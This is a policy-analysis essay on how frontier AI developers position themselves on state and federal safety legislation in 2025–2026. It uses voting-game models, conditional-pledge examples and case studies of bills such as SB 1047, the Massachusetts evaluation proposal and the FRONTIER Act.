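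The Chamber sent that message only eight days after the main August amendments, and fourteen associations can't easily renegotiate a joint position that quickly. But Anthropic had needed only six days to change its position. The amendments had removed much of the uncertainty Anthropic had complained about, such as the powers of an agency that didn't exist yet, which fits the theory that uncertainty makes companies resist. But they also reduced the penalties, so Anthropic might have changed its position simply because the bill would cost it less.

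### How opponents make a front last

A common front against a single bill breaks up easily, because the bill's author can win over some opponents with amendments. Opponents can stay united for longer by raising money before anyone has written the next bill, or by trying to stop states from passing such bills at all.

Leading the Future, the $125 million super PAC backed by Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, launched in August 2025. Its model was Fairshake, a fund that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024 to help friendly candidates and attack critics. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into each of its own two funds, one of them for California. A donor that expects legislators to write fewer or milder bills when they fear a well-funded opponent has reason to give before it knows which bill would hurt it. Executives who donate, as Brockman did, can also oppose regulation without their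 company taking a position.

Supporters of regulation built a similar network, Public First, led by two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican. Some Anthropic employees gave it large sums, and Anthropic itself announced a $20 million donation to its advocacy arm in February 2026. This was much less than Leading the Future had raised, but it meant that a candidate who favored AI safety rules could also expect help from the industry.

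Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favoring safety rules had done well. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results don't show that the industry's money was useless, because in such a one-sided election many candidates would have won or lost whatever the AI funds spent. But they probably made legislators less afraid that the industry would spend against them.

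Federal preemption could block many state bills at once. If a developer expects to lose 1/3 from one state's audit law, it expects to lose about 1.7 from five similar but separate laws, so it can justify spending five times as much to block all five as to fight one. Preemption also appeals to companies that disagree about which state bill is worst.

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri reports that supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Google, Meta and OpenAI supported federal preemption in some form, while Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

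Federal preemption of state AI laws returned to Congress in 2026 as part of the FRONTIER Act, but this time companies would have had to accept federal duties in exchange. That makes a common front harder to maintain, because a company that dislikes every state law may still prefer those laws to a federal audit it expects to fail. Representative Trahan's November proposal to spare stricter state laws would remove much of the industry's potential gain from preemption.

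Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so a moratorium without federal duties now looks very unlikely. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

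## What a competitor's position reveals

Developers read each other's letters on a bill. When Anthropic told Governor Newsom that SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm, OpenAI and Google could learn from its assessment because Anthropic builds similar models and would have faced the same duties.

An undecided developer can interpret a competitor's support for an audit standard in two ways. The competitor may have studied the text and found that companies like the two of them can bear the cost, which is a reason for the developer to support the standard too. Or the competitor may have found that it will do better than everyone else under the standard, perhaps by winning the developer's customers, which is a reason to oppose it.

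How a developer should interpret a competitor's position depends on what developers don't know. If they don't know how much audits will cost everyone, good news for one company is good news for the others. If they know roughly how many companies will gain but not which ones, each company that turns out to gain makes it less likely that the others will.

### A vote among three companies

*The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows that the second interpretation can defeat a standard even if every company expects to gain from it. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, by contrast, the uncertain voters expect to lose from the start.

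In their example, Ann, Bella and Carol vote on a policy that will give two of them 2 each and cost the third 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, and all three get nothing if the policy fails. Suppose that each runs an AI developer and the policy is an audit standard. Before anyone learns more, Ann expects:

(2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 3) = 1/3

All three should therefore vote yes. They would also adopt the standard, by 2 to 1, if they all knew their own results.

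Now suppose each voter has a small chance, λ, of privately learning her own result before the vote, perhaps from a trial audit. An informed winner votes yes and an informed loser votes no. Ann has learned nothing and expects other uninformed voters to vote no.

Ann's vote matters only if Bella and Carol split, so she should decide as if they had. Say Bella voted yes and Carol voted no. Bella must have learned that she will gain, since only informed winners vote yes. Either Ann or Carol is then the loser:

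- If Ann is the loser, Carol is a winner who voted no because she was uninformed. The chance that Carol was uninformed is 1 − λ.
- If Carol is the loser, she votes no whether or not she knows it, so the chance of her no vote is 1.

Ann and Carol were equally likely to be the loser beforehand, so Ann's chance of being a winner is now:

1 / (1 + (1 − λ)) = 1 / (2 − λ)

If λ is 10%, this comes to about 53%, down from 67%. She needs 60% to break even, because she would lose 3 or gain 2. The formula gives less than 60% whenever λ is below one third, so Ann votes no. Bella and Carol would reason the same way if they were uninformed, which confirms what Ann expected. Economists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing her own vote.

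The standard now passes only if both winners have learned their results, which happens 1% of the time when λ is 10%. Usually none of the three has learned her result, and each votes against a standard she expected to gain from because she fears that a supporter knows more than she does.

There is also a good equilibrium, in which the standard always passes. If Ann expects uninformed voters to vote yes, she can infer that anyone who votes no is an informed loser. If Bella and Carol split, one of them must be the loser, so Ann is sure to gain and should vote yes. Ali and colleagues prove that an equilibrium favoring the better policy always exists when few voters are informed, but voters have to coordinate on it.

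Making the information public also helps. If the three could see what each had learned, they would usually see that nobody had learned anything, and all would vote yes. But if exactly one had learned her result and it was good, the other two would each have only an even chance of gaining and would vote no. This case occurs about 16% of the time when λ is 10%. As λ approaches zero, public information almost always leads to the better choice.

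| What the three know and expect | How often the standard passes if λ is 10% |
|---|---|
| Each keeps her information private and expects uninformed voters to vote no | 1% |
| Everyone sees what everyone else has learned | 84% |
| Each keeps her information private and expects uninformed voters to vote yes | 100% |

### When one company's good news is bad for the others

The example depends on a fixed number of winners. If the gains and losses stay the same but audits are equally likely to suit all three companies or only one, each company still has a two-thirds chance of gaining. But if Ann learns that Bella will gain, she has more reason to vote yes, because audits are then more likely to suit everyone and her own chance of gaining rises to three quarters.

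Ali and colleagues turn this difference into a general condition. They consider what an uninformed voter would expect to gain if some of the other voters had received good news and none had received bad news. The choice is *adversely correlated* if her expected gain is negative for some number of voters with good news, from one up to half of the others, and *advantageously correlated* if it is not. They prove that, when few voters are informed, an adversely correlated choice has an equilibrium in which the worse policy almost always wins. If the choice is advantageously correlated, the better policy almost always wins in every equilibrium.

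The bad equilibrium can exist even when information isn't scarce. With many voters and the same proportions of winners and losers, it exists as long as each voter's chance of being informed is below two thirds. There are only a few frontier developers, though, so the three-voter case is probably closer to their situation.

Adverse correlation is more likely when losses are large relative to gains. A payment from winners to losers therefore compensates the losers and also gives undecided companies less reason to fear a competitor's support. Companies that are likely to benefit first increase that fear. Ali and colleagues show that other voters become more suspicious if a favored minority is sure to gain whenever anyone else does. A developer with years of audit experience might make its competitors suspicious in this way.

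News only about how many voters will gain can't cause adverse correlation, but news only about who will gain first does if the losses are large enough. A trial of audits would therefore be less likely to turn companies against a standard if it published the average cost across all developers than if it ranked them by cost.

Ali and colleagues apply this idea to the US bank bailout of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29 amid complaints that taxpayers would be rescuing Wall Street. It passed a revised bill on October 3, after a market crash had shown how much everyone stood to lose. But the revised bill also included new tax breaks and a higher limit on insured bank deposits, so the change in the vote can't be attributed to the crash alone.

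People may also be more suspicious than they should be. In an earlier experiment by Ali, Chloe Tergiman and colleagues, participants sensibly distrusted better-informed partners whose interests conflicted with theirs, but they also failed to trust partners whose interests matched their own. Executives who think the same way would treat a competitor's support as a threat even when it was good news.

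### When companies declare their positions in turn

In this model, voters don't learn each other's views of the standard. Ann only works out what Bella's vote would mean if Ann's own vote were decisive. Real developers publish letters and register positions, often weeks apart, so a later company can react to an earlier one.

Seeing a competitor's position first may matter less than one would expect. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione, 2000) studies two-option votes that treat all voters and both options alike. It proves that the symmetric equilibria of a simultaneous vote, in which voters use their information, are also equilibria when people vote in turn. This is because a voter who reasons as if her vote were decisive has already considered what the other votes would reveal.

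The bad equilibrium in the three-company example also survives. Suppose Bella votes yes first, in public, and everyone expects uninformed companies to vote no. Ann concludes that Bella knows she will gain, which leaves Ann with an even chance of gaining. If Ann votes yes, the standard passes and her expected loss is 0.5. If she votes no, the standard passes only if Carol also knows she will gain. With λ at 10%, this reduces Ann's expected loss to 0.15, so she votes no.

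If everyone instead expects uninformed companies to vote yes, Ann learns very little from Bella's vote. Ann's chance of gaining falls only from 67% to 66%, and she votes yes too. What a company reveals by supporting a standard depends on what others expected it to do. Support from a company that backs almost every safety bill is less informative than support from one that usually opposes them.

Real people seem to react differently to votes they can see. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa found that 50% to 80% of participants, depending on the feedback they received, voted against their own interest. Most of these mistakes happened because participants failed to draw conclusions from an event they had to imagine, such as a tie. They did better with events that had happened. Executives may therefore be more likely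 to ask what a competitor knows when they read its letter than when they vote by secret ballot.

The order can matter for other reasons. Steven Callander showed in *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (2007) that voters who want to be on the winning side may ignore their own information and copy the early votes. A developer might likewise support a popular bill, hoping that officials will listen to the company when they write the detailed rules.

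Going first can also be expensive. In *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms* (2007), Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey compared voting in turn with voting simultaneously in the laboratory. Voting in turn combined people's information better, but the early voters paid more of the cost of taking part. Similarly, the first developer to endorse a bill has to pay lawyers to study it and answer critics, while the others can wait and read its endorsement. A promise to support the bill only if others do would reduce the risk of going first.

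The voters in Callander's work and in the experiment by Battaglini and colleagues broadly agreed on what a good outcome was. The results therefore apply better to developers that want to know whether audits work than to developers that fear losing customers to each other.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose serving a customer costs one developer 8 and its only competitor 10. The first developer can charge about 10, because the competitor would lose money by charging less, and it earns about 2 per customer. An audit rule then adds 1 to the first developer's cost and 3 to its competitor's. The price can now rise to about 13, and the first developer earns about 4 per customer if customers keep buying. If the rule had added 1 to both companies' costs, the first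 developer would still have earned about 2.

Howard Marvel described an early example in *Factory Regulation* (1977). Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours in textile mills. Marvel argued that owners of steam-powered mills supported the law because it hurt water-powered mills more. Water-powered mills had to run long hours when the streams were high to make up for dry spells.

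In a more recent case, Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its largest competitors opposed the law, and some critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from the leading brand. Amanda Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) similarly argues that a company may support climate rules that are costly to itself if they are costlier still to its competitors.

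In each case, a company had a reason to want the rule but may not have supported it for that reason. Some steam-mill owners may have wanted shorter hours for children, and Philip Morris may have wanted predictable regulation after years of lawsuits. A competitor doesn't need to know the supporter's motive, because it doesn't change whether the rule costs the competitor more than the supporter.

The routine cost of an audit is probably too small to affect a frontier developer's prices much, but a delayed release or a bad public report could move many customers to a competitor. A developer that is ready for an outside evaluation might therefore gain from a rule requiring one when its competitors are unprepared, even if they all pay the evaluator the same fee.

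### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's critics say it wants to use regulation in this way. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spared smaller companies.

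Amodei's reply is fairly convincing about start-ups. Anthropic's proposed federal framework has a similar exemption. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A young competitor would have to grow a lot before the rules could hold it back.

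The exemption is a weaker answer if the target is OpenAI or Google, since the rules would cover both. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic accepts restrictions that its competitors don't yet face. In a proposal on November 30, 2026, Amodei asked for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model could help build later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to test a 14-day wait itself and had postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks. A company that only wanted to slow its rivals probably wouldn't start by slowing itself. But 14 days is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require, so Anthropic may be willing to accept the full wait only if its competitors must too.

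A company can also capture a rule by making it too weak. The complaint in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* was closer to this. Anthropic had given some congressional offices a draft federal bill that would have overridden certain state AI laws, including laws on outside evaluation. Thezvi thought the draft's federal standard was too weak to justify overriding them.

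Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a very strong standard. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed that federal law set a minimum that states could exceed.

Anthropic seems to want binding rules and a say in how strict they are. It supported the strictest state proposal of 2026, which came from Massachusetts, and it had little reason to do so if it wanted weak rules. It also circulated a draft that would override some strict state rules, which would make little sense if it wanted those rules to burden its competitors. This falls short of regulatory capture, although a company in that position may still choose rules that suit it.

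### The Massachusetts proposal

On July 23, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill covering housing, electric scooters, cryptocurrency kiosks and AI (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). The bill would require large AI developers to let outsiders evaluate their models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. An earlier draft would only have created a commission to study ideas such as third-party audits, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*.

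Under Senator Rush's amendment, which the Massachusetts Senate (2026) published the same day, the evaluator would judge the dangers for itself, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. It would have to publish its report within 30 days of giving it to the developer, and state in the report whether it disagreed with the developer's account of the risks. A separate annual audit would check compliance. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state couldn't use the evaluators' findings to stop a company from developing AI.

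Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and argued that states should act while there was no federal standard. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, said the bill would raise safety standards while letting innovation continue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Anthropic also paid for a poll of 1,264 registered voters. State House News Service's *Poll* (2026) reports that 75% supported requiring the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report incidents, with penalties if they don't. The pollsters finished three weeks before the Senate vote. The result doesn't show what voters thought of evaluations every four months.

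OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, who leads its state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He argued that inconsistent state laws would cause confusion without making anyone safer. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators on August 18 and 19 and later said the federal government should handle independent assessments.

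OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. But the amendment doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation. Any delay would be indirect, for example if evaluations took staff away from preparing a release, or if managers held back a model that they expected an evaluator to criticize.

Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, so companies couldn't be sure of the results or of whether they were complying. The amendment partly supports this objection. Evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to prepare a plan that includes standards for evaluators. The first evaluations could therefore take place before anyone had decided who was qualified to do them. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and still supported the bill, so it must have expected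 to do well or have seen more value in the evaluations.

OpenAI and Google could reasonably have taken Anthropic's support as evidence that the evaluations were bearable. Anthropic trains similar models and already works with evaluators who have access inside the company, InfoCom reports. But that experience may make the evaluations cheaper for Anthropic than for a company without it.

Anthropic's competitors also had some reason to treat its support as a warning. Every large developer would receive at least three public evaluations a year, which customers could compare. If Anthropic looked safer than OpenAI, for example, it might win some of OpenAI's business. A yearly check against a company's own framework gives customers less to compare, because each company is held to a different standard.

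OpenAI and Google probably learned little from Anthropic's support. The company had supported other state safety bills and had endorsed the milder AI provisions in Massachusetts before the Senate added the evaluations. Its rivals would have expected its support whether or not it had privately learned that it would do well.

OpenAI's opposition was more informative because it had supported annual audits in Illinois. A competitor might conclude that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders check its compliance but expected to suffer if they judged its models. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that week, so it had reason to fear a critical report. But its stated reason is also plausible, since OpenAI (2025) had warned Governor Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" almost a year before the Massachusetts vote.

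There is no direct evidence that OpenAI or Google opposed the proposal because Anthropic supported it. OpenAI sent its letters after Anthropic's endorsement, but also after the Senate had made the bill much stricter, and that change alone could explain the letters. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what OpenAI thought of the same text before and after it learned Anthropic's position.

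As of early December 2026, the proposal was still pending. The House had passed its own economic development bill by 148 to 2 on July 8, without the AI provisions. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, three senators and three representatives had been trying to agree on a common text since July 30. They included Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey, whose original bill didn't contain the provisions either, would also have to agree.

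The deadline is January 5, 2027, after which the bill expires and legislators would have to start again. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that in November the House majority leader doubted they would finish all 13 bills then under negotiation. On December 3, the House's budget chief expressed a similar doubt, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Both are among the six negotiators.

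If the whole bill expires, that will be weak evidence that OpenAI and Google persuaded anyone, because a dispute over another part of it, such as housing, could also have stopped it. If the negotiators instead drop the evaluations and pass the rest, the evidence will be stronger, but the House may just have kept to the position it took in July, before OpenAI sent its letters.

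## How public commitments change what companies support

Anthropic's competitors could predict that it would back the Massachusetts evaluations because it had already said publicly what kind of rules it wanted. A public commitment is a company's published promise about its safety practice or the rules it will support. Such a promise can make a mandatory standard less expensive for the company to comply with, or embarrassing to oppose. If the promise depends on what competitors do, it can also remove the company's fear of being the only supporter. But a company can also offer a promise as a reason not to pass a law.

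### When a promise becomes practice

Suppose a bill would require outside evaluations that cost 5 units a year, plus 0.5 for paperwork. A developer that has never hired an evaluator would pay 5.5. A developer that promised evaluations two years ago already pays the 5, so the bill would add only the 0.5 for paperwork, but it would also take away the developer's freedom to stop. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance that it will want to drop the evaluations in a given year, losing that option costs it another 1 on average, for a total of 1.5.

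A developer that has kept a public commitment to have its models evaluated knows how its models and records did, while one that hasn't can only guess how its own would do. Keeping such a commitment can therefore remove some of the uncertainty that makes companies oppose a standard.

SB 53 is a good example of a rule that would cost many developers little to follow. McKay points out in *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* that many frontier developers already followed the practices it would require. Other states later wrote the same practices into law.

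Companies do change their promises. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Anthropic amended its core safety policy as competition grew, and the institute's Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If the legal framework commits the company to less than the voluntary policy does, the company can loosen its practice without breaking the law.

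The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were an early test of whether companies keep their promises. Sixteen companies signed them at an international AI summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't do this.

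By March 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty companies as having published a policy. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and it missed its own date for the final version. Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a safety report and published one a few weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied.

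Most of the largest American developers therefore had a framework by the time California required one. This probably helps explain why they fought SB 53 less hard than SB 1047, though SB 53 was also a much milder bill.

### When a promise makes opposition embarrassing

OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments, and within three months all three had objected to SB 1047. The bill would have required them to do much of what they had just promised, including holding back a model that remained too dangerous. Scott Wiener pointed this out repeatedly, but none of the three changed its position. They could reasonably have answered that a company that sets its own risk thresholds accepts much less obligation than one whose thresholds a state attorney general can challenge.

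A promise is harder to break if somebody else can check it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, but those that sign can use it to show that they comply, while the others have to find their own way to prove it.

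OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments, under which it judged its own models, but it rejected a code that a regulator would use to judge them. This suggests Meta cared a good deal about who judged its models. xAI's partial signature is more informative than Meta's refusal because it shows which duties xAI objected to. If xAI had refused to sign any of the code, outsiders might have assumed it disliked the safety rules.

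In August 2026, OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations every four months. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. OpenAI can still argue that a state shouldn't run such a system, or that a private contract is easier to adjust than a statute. But it would now struggle to argue that outside evaluation of its models is impractical, because critics could quote Altman's specific promise.

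### When a promise depends on what others do

A developer may want a standard but keep quiet because it doesn't want to be the only one asking for it. Suppose three developers would each gain 2 if all of them supported a standard. If any of them opposes it, the standard fails. Each supporter then loses 1, because it has paid lawyers and annoyed its investors, and each opponent gets 0.

If all three support the standard, a developer that drops out gets 0 instead of 2. If all three oppose it, a developer that switches alone gets −1 instead of 0. Both outcomes are stable because no developer gains by being the only one to change. So the three can keep opposing the standard even though each would do better if they all supported it.

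A conditional commitment can move three AI developers from opposing a mandatory safety standard to supporting it. Each developer promises to support the standard only if the other two do, and otherwise counts as an opponent.

| What the other two do | Result of supporting | Result of opposing | Result of the conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One supports | −1 | 0 | 0 |
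| Neither supports | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The pledge never does worse than opposing, and it does better if the other two developers join. Plain support risks a loss and yields an average gain only if the chance that both others will support the standard is above one third. If they decide independently, each must be at least 58% likely to support it. With five developers and the same gains and losses, that figure rises to 76%.

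Somebody has to collect the pledges and announce that they have all taken effect together. Otherwise, each developer could wait for the other two to go first.

Requiring every developer to join gives each one a veto, and any developer that expects the standard to hurt it will use that veto. With three developers, the organizers could require only two to join, but the third could then stay out and win customers while the other two bear the costs.

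The example also assumes that developers know what they stand to gain. If a competitor supports a standard because it has learned that it will benefit, its support may be a sign that the standard will hurt the others. A conditional pledge would then take effect just when the standard had become more likely to hurt the developer that made the pledge. The pledge keeps that developer from being the only supporter, but it could still lose from the standard.

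Many people like to make their contribution depend on what others give. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 points. Every point put into a common pot returned 0.4 points to each of the four members, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6 points.

Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The table was binding for one randomly chosen member of each group. Half offered more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. Another 30% offered nothing, whatever the others gave.

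If developers behaved like these students, a pledge that needed all three developers would often fail, because the chance that none of three randomly chosen students refused outright is 0.7³, or about 34%. But the developers in the example above have a better reason to join, since they gain nothing by holding out.

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Robyn Dawes and colleagues ran an experiment comparing the fear of contributing in vain with the temptation to let others pay. They put people in groups of seven and gave each person $5. If enough members gave up their $5, everyone in the group received $10, including those who had kept their money. About half of the participants contributed.

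In a second version, contributors got their $5 back if too few people joined them, which removed the fear of losing it for nothing, much as a conditional pledge does. The share of members who contributed rose only to about 60%, and when the researchers repeated the comparison, the refund made almost no difference. In another version, members who had kept their $5 lost it if the group succeeded, so they gained nothing by holding out, and almost 90% contributed.

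A mandatory standard resembles this last version because it binds the holdouts too. The results suggest that conditional pledges would help most where companies don't profit from staying out, and that a law would be more effective where they do. But the participants were strangers who decided only once, over small sums. A handful of developers that deal with each other every month can punish a holdout in ways the participants couldn't.

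### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access, whatever its competitors did. But common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need agreement across the industry, and an agreement with authoritarian governments would come after that or alongside it.

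Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main difficulty is probably competition law, because when rivals agree to hold back products, regulators tend to treat the agreement as a cartel.

Altman agreed on the need to slow down and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they developed.

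None of these statements was a conditional commitment like the one in the example, because none specified how many companies would have to join or how much the company would then slow down. Altman's reply shows that one company's promise can lead another to match it, but that promise was about evaluators, which cost a developer far less than delaying its next model. President Trump, whose government would have had to approve any wider agreement, rejected the slowdown.

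Amodei thinks one company's promise can also spread through competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits did this, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

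### When a promise replaces a law

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for letting voluntary commitments come first. Many companies have adopted "if-then" commitments, promising to add specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Karnofsky compares these to the first rough version of a software product, which a company can test and improve quickly. He would rather have policymakers encourage frequent revision than impose detailed rules or wait for the science to mature.

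Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, see the same commitments as a way to steer lawmakers toward letting companies regulate themselves. They quote Amodei's 2024 comments on SB 1047, in which he cited how new the science is as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". They argue that a company can do useful safety work and also use it to keep control of the rules, and they don't claim that the underlying safety techniques fail.

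These two views are compatible, because a company's promise can be a sensible starting point for a rule even if the company would prefer that the rule never be adopted. A company's response when legislators propose to make its promise binding is therefore good evidence of its intentions.

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. The leaders of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

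Nobody can enforce the accord, though its text allows the measures to become law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He had resisted new safety rules before the companies promised anything, so the accord probably gave him a better argument for his position without changing it.

Supporters of legislation had tried to prevent this. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organizations had written to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would not be enough without binding federal standards. Some legislators still welcomed voluntary action. According to the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state safety laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Those lawmakers had already passed their laws, so they faced less risk that a voluntary promise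 would replace legislation.

Anthropic didn't treat the accord as a substitute for a law. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued in November that one company breaking its voluntary promises could be enough to endanger the public. By then, Anthropic had to explain a proposal for a federal law that many of its usual allies disliked.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals eight days apart. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference was that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse one, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

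Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also argued that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules matched or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it argued, Congress should override only state rules on matters the federal law covered, and obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

On October 16, Politico published the confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company described the draft as a version of the June framework. Critics compared the draft with that framework and with the FRONTIER Act.

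| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Independent evaluators who publish their reviews; licensing to be explored | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Yearly compliance audits; licensed verifiers also assess the largest developers |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including agency orders and lawsuits | Commerce must convince a federal court that the risk is imminent | Commerce can issue an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
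| Detailed rules | An agency reviews who is covered and may issue guidance | Almost no power to write rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
| State laws | Overridden only by a strong federal regime, and narrowly | Overrides laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overrides new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

Anthropic's leaked draft bill and the FRONTIER Act differed most in the power to stop a model. The draft allowed this only if the risk involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers, but the Commerce Secretary could act without going to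 court first, according to BillTrack50. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million, and individuals could face up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA's *HR9925*.

The two bills also give evaluators different incentives. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier must show that it is independent of the industry and submit its methods for approval. It can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could choose and pay a self-certified evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding check at the lowest price.

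Anthropic's draft would have suited a developer worried about uncertainty better than the FRONTIER Act. The act asks verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two verifiers could easily disagree. It does reduce one kind of uncertainty, because officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Anthropic's draft would have given officials little room to add duties and left the final decision on stopping a model to a judge. A company that simply wanted weaker enforcement would also have preferred those terms.

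### The critics and Anthropic's reply

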